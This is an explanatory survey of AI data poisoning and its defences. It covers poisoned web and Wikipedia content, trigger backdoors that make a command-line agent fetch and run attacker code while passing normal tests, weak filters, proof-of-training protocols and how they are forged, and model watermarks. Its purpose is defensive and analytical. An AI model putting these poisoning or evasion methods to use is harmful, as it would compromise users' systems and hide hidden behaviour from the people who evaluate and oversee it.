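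Volunteers revert most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit made just before an article is captured stays in that snapshot permanently. From past edit logs, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They consider poisoning on that scale unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers. Holding each snapshot for a day before release and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time would remove about 90% of the vandalism.

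Under a defense proposed for the image lists, curators publish a SHA-256 hash beside each address, and downloading programs discard any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now have such hashes. The check completely stops attackers from replacing the images at listed addresses, but it also rejects images that have only been resized or recompressed, because their hashes change too. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A strict check would discard 62% of the available images, although the search for attacks had found nothing malicious in this dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a harmful picture until it passes.

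Hash lists are less useful for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. Nobody has checked the original pages, so there is no trusted version to compare later ones with.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the training data, which made attacks on large models look impractical because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger training sets really require more poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

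The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for poisoned documents being a smaller share of their training data.

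The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the clean documents had the same average length as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million of them, and one document in 620,000 was poisoned.

However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not give these models post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

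### Backdoors that survive clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained each model, using only clean data, to act as an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

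The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the largest model's rate was 10.5% by the same measure. Counting one success in 32 attempts is generous to the attacker, though a widely used agent would give an attacker many attempts.

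Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability, so a developer who checked only performance would have had no reason to suspect them.

This attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. The poison was 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, based on the average length that Hu and colleagues' figures imply. When they used only 2,500, with the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, and that result comes from a single training run. Because every model read the same amount of text, the experiment also can't show whether a larger corpus would need more poison. Together, the two studies don't show that 250 documents can take over an agent.

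Post-training can remove most of the effect of other kinds of poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank the gap from 19 points to less than 3.

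Larger models lost more of this bias in fine-tuning, whereas the larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiment kept more of the backdoor. The trigger may explain the difference. Clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which could weaken a general preference, but it is less likely to include examples that teach the model to ignore a trigger.

### Whether filters remove the poison

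Before training, developers filter web text to remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how much malicious text would get through if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. The program that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they simulated, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that malicious comments would get through on 0.13% of all crawled pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset.

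An attacker could reach that share by trying every page. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, where spam protection would stop some attempts. But the filters gave little protection, since replacing genuine comments with malicious ones had no significant effect on whether a page passed.

Some opponents of AI are already trying to spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the output of tools that feed web crawlers generated nonsense or deliberately faulty material. It reports 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's captures from January to June 2026. One earlier page had reached FineWeb, a filtered training dataset. Only 14 of the 564 documents came from a service designed to poison models, and most of the rest came from tools meant to waste crawlers' time.

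Zhang and colleagues also ran that service's code through a public set of filters for programming data. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although 66.5% of the samples checked by hand contained real errors. The filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it is correct. This is evidence of weak filtering more than of successful attacks, because faulty code is not a backdoor and fourteen documents are far fewer than the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

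### The recall a filter would need

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded, so suppose a filter must let through no more than 100. If *N* poisoned documents reach the filter, its recall must be at least 1 − 100/*N*.

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall needed to leave 100 |
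|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

A mediocre filter could stop an attacker who plants only 250 documents, but the attacker can respond by planting more. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, and add that the documents in their strongest attack contained little that a filter could detect.

Measured recall on text is much lower. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text on a set of poisoned fine-tuning examples. Most configurations caught none of the examples, and the best caught 40%. At 40% recall, an attacker would need to plant only about 420 documents for 250 to go undetected.

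Results for captioned images are better. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 datasets, while three rival filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9%. At that average, an attacker would have to plant about 15,600 examples for 250 to survive. The filter also discarded 5.4% of the clean examples. At the same rate, a corpus of 155 million documents would lose 8.4 million clean ones. Developers who already discard most of what they crawl might accept that loss. It is unknown whether any text filter can match this recall.

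Some harmful data may contain nothing a filter could recognise. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned data can survive defences that inspect or filter the dataset. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

Earlier research on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a related effect called subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misalignment also spread through data that looked harmless, but only when both models had started from the same base model. Developers could therefore reduce this risk by recording which model generated each dataset, even though reading the numbers would not reveal the trait.

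### What a data record catches

A curator's hash cannot detect harmful content that was in the data before the curator hashed it, but other information in a provenance record can help with the attacks the hash misses.

| How the bad data gets in | Does the curator's hash expose it? | Other information that could help |
|---|---|---|
| An image changes after the curator lists its address | Yes, but harmless changes fail too | Who owned the domain at each date |
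| Somebody edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No, the hash covers the edited article | When the edit was made and whether moderators reverted it |
| Somebody posts a malicious comment before a crawl | No | Whether the page accepts anonymous posts |
| A paid contributor writes poisoned examples | No | Which contributor wrote each example |
| A misaligned model generates the data | No | Which model it was, and its base model |

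Graf and colleagues suggest using such information to give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or to treat comments separately from the main article. They also suggest comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier. These measures would lower the attacker's chances but wouldn't identify which documents are malicious, and the developer would lose some genuine discussion.

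Records are more dependable after someone has discovered the poison. A laboratory that kept the address, date and hash of every training document could work out which of its models were trained on the poisoned ones. Tracing the damage beyond its own models would be difficult, because most publishers on Hugging Face do not name their training datasets.

Deleting the poisoned documents from the dataset does not remove what the model learned from them. To remove it, the laboratory could go back to a copy of the weights saved before training reached any poisoned document, and continue from there with clean data. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through training, this would mean repeating almost the entire run, because the first one would appear on average after 1/251 of it, or 0.4%. If only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the software firm could go back to the base model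 and repeat just the fine-tuning, which is much cheaper.

### Official guidance on data security

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance published in May 2025 by security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed, checking hashes whenever data moves, and signing datasets with quantum-resistant methods. The last recommendation came more than a year before the December 2026 warnings about older cryptography. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, addressed the guidance to defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

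For lists of web addresses, the guidance adopts Carlini and colleagues' defence and adds that curators should recheck the pages periodically. It also recommends that curators certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious when they published it. A curator could certify this honestly and still be wrong, because filters miss so much poisoned data. For model developers, the guidance recommends a weaker certification, that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. Good records would let them support that claim.

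The agencies call filtering malicious material out of crawled data "a best-effort endeavor". They suggest trusting information only if it appears on many websites, which would stop an attacker with a few domains but give less protection against one who could post the same comment on thousands of unrelated sites. They also advise organisations that can't examine crawled datasets properly not to use them for now.

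Later experiments cast doubt on two other recommendations. The guidance proposes adding clean data to outweigh a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents still worked when mixed with much larger amounts of clean data. The guidance also says that sudden changes in a system's accuracy or behaviour may indicate an attack. Checking for such changes could reveal crude poisoning, but Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents performed normally until the trigger appeared.

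### A standard for describing datasets

Records are easier to search and compare if everyone uses the same fields. *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), from the business consortium Data & Trust Alliance, proposed eight: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage (the history of earlier data that went into the dataset). Each dataset's record also gets a unique identifier. In March 2025 the standards organisation OASIS announced a committee to develop the proposal further, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance’s Data Provenance Standards* (2025).

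If the software firm bought its ten thousand insurance questions from a supplier, the record might show that paid contributors wrote them in April, that they were based on an earlier set of customer emails, and that the firm may use them commercially. The generation-method field could show that a language model wrote the answers, which would matter if subliminal learning was a concern. If the emails later turned out to be malicious, the lineage field would help the firm find every dataset derived from them. But the supplier fills in the fields, and none of the eight records whether anyone has checked the answers.

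The standard is also better suited to business data than to the open web. OASIS Open's *Call for Participation* describes labels for whole databases, tables and columns. An accurate record for a corpus of 155 million web pages could list its source as a web crawl, its date as last spring and its type as text. The defences that Graf and colleagues suggest would require a record for each page, preferably one that separates the article from the comments below it.

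## Tests of protocols that prove how a model was trained

An accurate record of a dataset does not show that a laboratory trained its model only on that data. Repeating the training to check would cost as much as the original run, and rounding differences would probably make the result inconclusive.

Researchers have looked for evidence that takes less computation than repeating the whole training run but would still convince someone who does not trust the trainer. Some protocols repeat only parts of the run, and others use a mathematical proof instead. A recent alternative proves a fact about the finished model rather than its training. Trusted execution environments are faster than mathematical proofs, but they require trust in the chip maker and in anyone with physical access to the server.

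### Repeating parts of a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trainers keep a log. At intervals, the trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records the training examples used between checkpoints. An auditor picks a checkpoint, trains from it on the listed examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To save effort, the auditor can check only some intervals, such as those where the weights changed most.

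One of the main aims of these protocols was to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief who copies only the final weights has no training log and would have to forge one. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training, so a forger would save no computation.

Because of rounding, an honest replay rarely lands exactly on the next checkpoint. The auditor therefore has to accept any result within a set distance of it, and a forger can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the stolen weights are 100 units away from a random starting point, and the auditor accepts errors of up to 0.01 units. The forger logs 20,000 evenly spaced points along the straight line between the two as checkpoints, each 0.005 units from the last. The forger also logs a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and makes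 it so small that a replay moves them by less than 0.005 units. Every replay then ends within 0.01 units of the next checkpoint, although the forger never trained anything.

An auditor could reject a forged training record that uses an odd learning rate. *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) describes a subtler forgery, in which the attacker slightly alters the training examples until training on them moves the weights close to the next fake checkpoint. This takes some computation, but much less than real training.

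In 2023 all seven original researchers co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites it for a problem that also affects honest-looking trainers. An attacker can make many small changes to the weights, each within the tolerance, that add up to a large one.

### Random seeds and memorization

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stricter protocol, proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The trainer commits to a random seed, a number from which a program generates all its random choices. Anyone with the seed can recompute the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a forger can no longer choose them freely. This also makes it harder to plant the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, which requires tampering only with the random numbers used at the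 start of training. The protocol works best if the trainer cannot try thousands of seeds and pick the one that suits them.

The protocol also tests for memorization. For a short time after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well. An auditor can measure how well successive checkpoints predict each batch of examples, and should see an improvement just after the model trains on it. If the log lists a batch that the trainer skipped, the improvement will be missing.

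The memorization test is much weaker at detecting added data. A model trained on the declared examples plus some secret ones will still memorize the declared examples at the right times, and the auditor can't test for the secret examples without having them. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tried the method and found that it could not reliably detect added data. This gap is serious because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 extra documents to plant a backdoor.

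### Replay without a tolerance

If every processor rounded the same way, an auditor could demand an exact match. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, using software that makes every processor add numbers in the same order and follow the same rounding rules. An auditor can replay one step of the cluster's training on a single computer, including an Apple computer or one with a consumer graphics card, and get identical bits. The team published all the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

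The team estimates that training with the protocol takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training, but this excludes the time spent hashing. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for ordinary software, so it was 6.7 times slower. Training on 400 billion tokens took almost 28 days and would have taken about four with ordinary software.

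Replaying the whole run on one of the cluster's 48 graphics processors would still take roughly two and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. A dishonest trainer could still hide something in any step the volunteers haven't checked.

The run had about 85,000 steps, each covering some 4.7 million tokens. All 250 poisoned documents from the experiment by Souly and colleagues would fit into a tenth of one step. If auditors replay a random 1% of steps, their chance of catching undeclared data depends on how widely the trainer spread it:

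| Steps containing undeclared data | Chance that a 1% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |

A model might not learn a backdoor from a single step, or might forget it later. But the attacker has a reason to use as few steps as will work.

Liu and Sharma also replay 1% of steps, and add a check that takes little compute on all the others. After each step, their program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random numbers and hashes the much smaller result. This links the end of one step to the start of the next, so the trainer cannot swap the weights in between undetected. When they trained a two-billion-parameter model, the process took at most 19% longer than usual.

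Their system almost always detected added data when the amount was large enough to matter by the standards of earlier poisoning research. However, they spread the additions evenly through the run, which makes them easiest for a random sample to catch. The replays also run on machines the trainer controls, so in the practical version the auditor has to make the strong assumption that the trainer cannot imitate or alter a deliberately obscured checking program.

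### Auditing a hired trainer

Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company saves the full training state every few steps and hashes a record of each step. It must seal these records before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to check, so it cannot alter only the chosen ones. A replay of the chosen steps must match the original run bit for bit.

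The company reports how much the model's error and weights changed at each training step. The auditor devotes about 80% of its checks to the 15% of steps with the most unusual values and chooses the rest at random. Because a dishonest company could falsify the reports, the auditor uses them only to choose which steps to check, and the replay determines whether a step passes.

In the main test, the researchers trained an adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model over 100 steps. They falsified the reported error at step 19 and the reported weight change at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps to check. Seven passed before step 35 failed, because the company had reported no change in the weights and replaying the step produced one. The auditor stopped there without reaching step 51. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults. Training had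 taken 363 seconds, and this partial audit took 145.

Checking the steps that look unusual does not always save time. In a test on a smaller model, the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five of 100 steps. An auditor needed 12 targeted checks for a 90% chance of picking at least one altered step, compared with 37 random checks, and the audit took about half as long. When the researchers skipped five updates, none of those steps looked unusual, and the targeted method needed 46 checks and 38% more time than random checking. The researchers calculated these numbers knowing which steps they had altered. Without that knowledge, a real auditor could not tell in advance whether targeting would help.

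ReplayAudit requires the auditor to use the same type of processor and the same software as the company. Making the training exactly repeatable slowed it by 13% to 50% for the seven-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the examples. The auditor also has to see the weights and data. A customer who supplied the data may not mind, but a laboratory with trade secrets would.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

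A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The trainer first commits to those numbers by publishing a short value that fixes them without disclosing them, much as a hash does. The trainer then rewrites the calculation as equations, which the auditor tests at random points.

A small example shows why a random test can be enough. Suppose the correct result is the formula 3x + 2, but a dishonest trainer claims that it is 5x + 1. The arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 100 and wraps around like a clock, so the two formulas agree only when x is 51, where both give 54. If the auditor picks x at random, the chance of missing the false claim is 1 in 101. Real proofs use more complicated formulas but draw x from a much larger range, about 2^254 numbers in one system, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The auditor does not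 need to know the correct formula, because the trainer's commitments are enough to confirm its value at the chosen point.

A proof of a training step has to cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how each weight should change, and the update itself. The proof can hide the data and weights but not the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the method is in effect written into the proof or the program that checks it.

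### The price of proving a fine-tuning step

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves each step of training an adapter while the base model stays fixed. Proving one step on one example took 122 seconds for a model with three billion parameters and up to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the numbers took another 156 to 554 seconds. An auditor could check the proof in less than four seconds.

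Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a cost survey by the same three researchers who built ReplayAudit, measured VeriLoRA again. Wang also worked on VeriLoRA, so this was not an outside test, but the results were less flattering than the published figures. The survey quotes a slowdown of about 1,000 times from the earlier work. Its own measurements for a seven-billion-parameter model were at least five times worse:

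| Length of the training example | Time to prove one step | Slowdown compared with an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 times |
| 512 tokens | 76 seconds | 9,000 times |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 times |

At these speeds, the software firm could train an adapter on its ten thousand insurance questions in about a minute and a half, if each question was 512 tokens long and took one step. Proving those steps would take almost nine days on one graphics processor. Proving steps in parallel on several machines would shorten the wait but not lower the cost.

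Much of the computational overhead arises because AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while VeriLoRA's proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proofs must also account for every intermediate value. For one step of a seven-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one graphics processor only because it handles the layers one at a time.

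The programs in the survey also convert models to whole-number arithmetic before proving anything. If the trainer used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the proof describes a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights. Programming mistakes can create larger gaps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that a rewritten version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a model gave a particular answer, accepted altered weights because the code did not tie their values to the claim.

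The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) took 17 to 31 seconds per step in the survey's comparison. It appears faster than VeriLoRA, but the times can't be compared fairly because it used two to four graphics processors and the size of its model is unknown.

### Proofs about the finished model

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the work of proving each training step by proving only how the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights, and then the auditor chooses some text. The trainer proves the model's score on that text, such as how well it predicts each next word. Because the weights are fixed first, the trainer cannot adjust the model after seeing the test.

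For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the covered operations take an estimated 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check, regardless of how long the training lasted. Liang and colleagues calculated the 131 seconds by adding up separate benchmarks of the model's operations rather than timing one complete proof. They used artificial numbers instead of real weights and estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. Committing to the weights would take about another half hour, but the trainer could reuse that commitment in later audits.

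The software firm could use such a proof to show that its model does well on claims questions the insurer wrote, without handing over the weights. But a model trained on poisoned web pages could get the same score. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues built did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, and a proof of those results would have been valid. The insurer would discover the backdoor only if its questions happened to contain the trigger.

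### Feasibility for the largest models

Among the systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* compares, the largest proof of a training step covers an adapter for a 13-billion-parameter model, and no proof covers the full pretraining of a language model. Training OPEN-1B with ordinary software would have taken about four days. If proving that training were 5,000 times slower, the lowest slowdown in the VeriLoRA measurements, the same cluster would need about 56 years. This estimate is probably too low, because pretraining changes every weight and not just a small adapter. The largest commercial models also need far more computation than OPEN-1B.

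Shavit, who helped design proof-of-training-data, also considers zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Shavit's alternative, in which the trainer and auditor run the checks on a neutral computer cluster that both trust. This would hide the data from the auditor without the computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires, but rivals would have to agree on who builds and guards the cluster.

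For the medium term, the survey recommends that the trainer commit to the intermediate results during training and later prove only a random sample of steps. A system that works this way, but uses trusted hardware instead of proofs, increased fine-tuning time by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples, so the firm's ten thousand questions would require about 0.9 to 1.5 terabytes. Like partial replay, sampling would probably miss a trainer who cheated in only a few steps.

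So far, replay is the only one of these methods that researchers have used on the full pretraining of language models, and those models had at most about two billion parameters.

### Correct proofs over poisoned data

A correct proof of training does not show that the data is harmless. If the paid contributors who wrote the firm's insurance questions included 300 harmful answers, the firm could prove that it trained exactly as promised, and the model would still be poisoned. ReplayAudit explicitly excludes this case from the attacks it is designed to stop.

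Anyone can search OPEN-1B's training data for suspicious documents, and a completed open audit would confirm that the trainer used no other data. A zero-knowledge proof gives the insurer less information, because the privacy that appeals to the firm also hides the 300 answers.

A training certificate can help trace a document that is later found to be harmful. Liu and Sharma's certificate lets an auditor check whether the model trained on a particular text, so users would not have to rely on the laboratory's own account.

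## How a watermark is put into a model

A thief can discard a model's signatures and training certificates, so a laboratory may build a watermark into the model before releasing it. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) says that an ideal watermark for an image classifier should barely affect accuracy, survive changes to the model, be absent from models that other people trained independently, and be hard to find without the secret key. These aims conflict, because a stronger signal is easier to detect after the model changes but is also more likely to harm the model's performance or be noticed by the thief.

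The owner usually tests a suspect model first, and a judge repeats the test if there is a dispute. White-box tests need a copy of the model's weights. A company that offers a stolen model through a website will not hand over the weights, so the owner may need a black-box test, which uses only the model's answers.

| Watermark | What the verifier needs from the suspect | What the owner keeps secret |
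|---|---|---|
| Bits in the weights | The weights | A table of random numbers |
| Trigger set | Answers to chosen queries | The queries and expected answers |
| Watermarked text | A sample of its text | The rule that favours some words |
| Noise in the weights | A sample of its text, or the weights | The noise |

### Bits in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a 256-bit message in an image classifier. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. They added a second term:

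total loss = task loss + λ × watermark loss

The number λ, which they set to 0.01, controls how much the watermark counts. The secret key is a matrix X of random numbers, with a row for each bit of the message and a column for each value that carries the watermark. These values, written w, are averages of the weights in one layer. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each value by the matching number in row j and adds the products:

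sⱼ = Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ

The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the values are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the row is 1, −2 and 0.5, each product is 0.2 and the sum is 0.6, so the bit is 1.

The watermark loss penalises sums with the wrong sign. It converts each sum into a probability, yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−sⱼ)), and compares that with the bit bⱼ that the owner wants:

watermark loss = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

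In the example, y is 0.65. The penalty is 0.44 if the owner wants a 1 and 1.04 if the owner wants a 0, so training pushes the weights towards the message.

The marked classifier misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. Uchida and colleagues explain that such networks have more weights than they need, so many different settings work equally well. When the weights were instead edited after training, without regard to the task, even the gentlest edit that stored the whole message raised the error rate to 10.57%.

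Storing each bit in a single value made many weights unusually large, which could reveal the watermark. Using a random matrix instead spread each bit across all the values and hardly changed the overall distribution of weights. With a random matrix, an unrelated model gets each bit right half the time, so it has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching the whole 256-bit message.

Newer methods for language models hide bits in the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with facts the model already gets right, such as Paris being the capital of France. Dai, Li and colleagues edit the weights so that the model's internal representation of "Paris" lines up with a secret direction that stands for 0 or 1, without changing the model's answer. They argue that a thief who keeps the fact will also keep the watermark. However, a model could represent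 the same fact in another way.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, also use secret directions, and average the evidence over many prompts:

score = average of mⱼ(kⱼ · z(x))/‖kⱼ‖

Here z(x) is part of the model's internal state after prompt x, kⱼ is a secret direction, and mⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on the message. If unrelated models' scores follow a normal distribution around zero, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13%. One unmarked model scored 1.37 and its marked version scored 5.09, so an owner should check the normal-distribution assumption on many unrelated models.

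### Trigger sets and planted fingerprints

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) developed a watermark that the owner can detect from the model's answers alone. They collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". During training, they added two of these images to each batch of 100 ordinary ones. The finished model gave the assigned label for all 100 images, while an unmarked model with ten possible labels matched only seven. Accuracy on ordinary images was 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without it.

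This is in effect a backdoor, and the labels have to be wrong or arbitrary, because any good model would match correct ones.

To decide how many matches are enough, the owner can calculate how often an unrelated model would reach that number by chance. With 20 triggers and ten classes, the model matches each random label with probability 0.1. The chance of at least 15 matches is:

Σ C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), for k from 15 to 20

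C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k triggers match. There are 15,504 ways to match exactly 15, and these account for nearly all of the false-alarm rate of about 9 in a trillion. The owner could therefore lose five triggers to later changes and still have convincing evidence. Lowering the threshold to ten matches would raise the false-alarm rate to about 7 in a million.

This calculation holds even if the unrelated model makes predictable mistakes. If it called every abstract image a frog, it would still match only about a tenth of the random labels. But the labels must be random, and the owner must choose them without reference to the suspect model.

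For language models, the triggers can be secret questions. Dai and colleagues describe Instructional Fingerprinting, which fine-tunes a model on confidential instructions and responses until it reliably gives the chosen response. The "marmalade" reply is a fingerprint of this kind. A language model can give many possible answers, so chance matches can be much rarer. If an unrelated model gave each secret response with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, the probability of it matching all five would be 1 in 10^15.

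The terminology varies. Adi and colleagues call their trigger set a watermark, while *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies even bits embedded in the weights as an "invasive" fingerprint.

Once the owner reveals the triggers in a dispute, anyone can retrain a copy of the model to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several sets of triggers and revealing one set at a time, or using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the answers match without revealing the triggers. For the proof, the owner first has to show that the hidden labels are wrong. The verifier picks about half the triggers at random, and the owner opens them. If ten labels failed this requirement, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 1,000.

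### Watermarked text from an open-weight model

A model's ordinary text can also carry a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the green-list rule in 2023. It uses a secret key and the preceding token to determine which part of the vocabulary is "green" for the next token. The program raises the scores of the green tokens by δ and then chooses a token as usual.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a quarter of the vocabulary is green and δ is 2. This multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25%, it rises to 71%. If one red token had a probability of 99% and the green tokens shared the other 1%, their probability rises only to 7%, so the watermark is weak in predictable text.

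The owner detects the watermark by counting the green tokens, G, among the T tokens in a text. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the test statistic is:

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

An unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 50 green tokens on average. A text of the same length with 90 is 6.5 standard deviations above that average (z = 6.5), so it is very unlikely to be unmarked.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the step that raises the green scores. The owner therefore has to train the preference into the weights, usually by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Here the teacher uses the green-list rule. The simpler method trains the student on the teacher's text by minimising −Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), which makes the teacher's choices more likely. If the owner has access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn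 from all of them:

student loss = Σₜ KL(teacher's green-boosted probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

KL is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and is zero when they are the same.

Student models learn the rule imperfectly. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that a detector gives a marked text a higher score than an unmarked one. This was 0.99 for the teacher and 0.84 for its student. When the green list depended on a longer stretch of preceding text, the student's figure was only 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

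One method trains the watermarking rule and the student model together, so that the rule is one the student can learn. The owner keeps the trained rule secret and scores a text by averaging the preference the rule gives to each token. The method detected 92% of marked texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, study a detector that compares how likely a text is under the marked and original models, using a log-likelihood ratio:

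Σₜ log [p_marked(xₜ | earlier tokens)/p_original(xₜ | earlier tokens)]

The detector flagged none of the 500 unmarked continuations tested for each model. This is encouraging, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none for any one model.

A text watermark does not identify who ran the model. As Gloaguen and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights can make the model produce harmful text that carries the watermark. The watermark also may not prove that somebody copied the weights, because another model can learn it by training on watermarked text.

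### Noise in the weights

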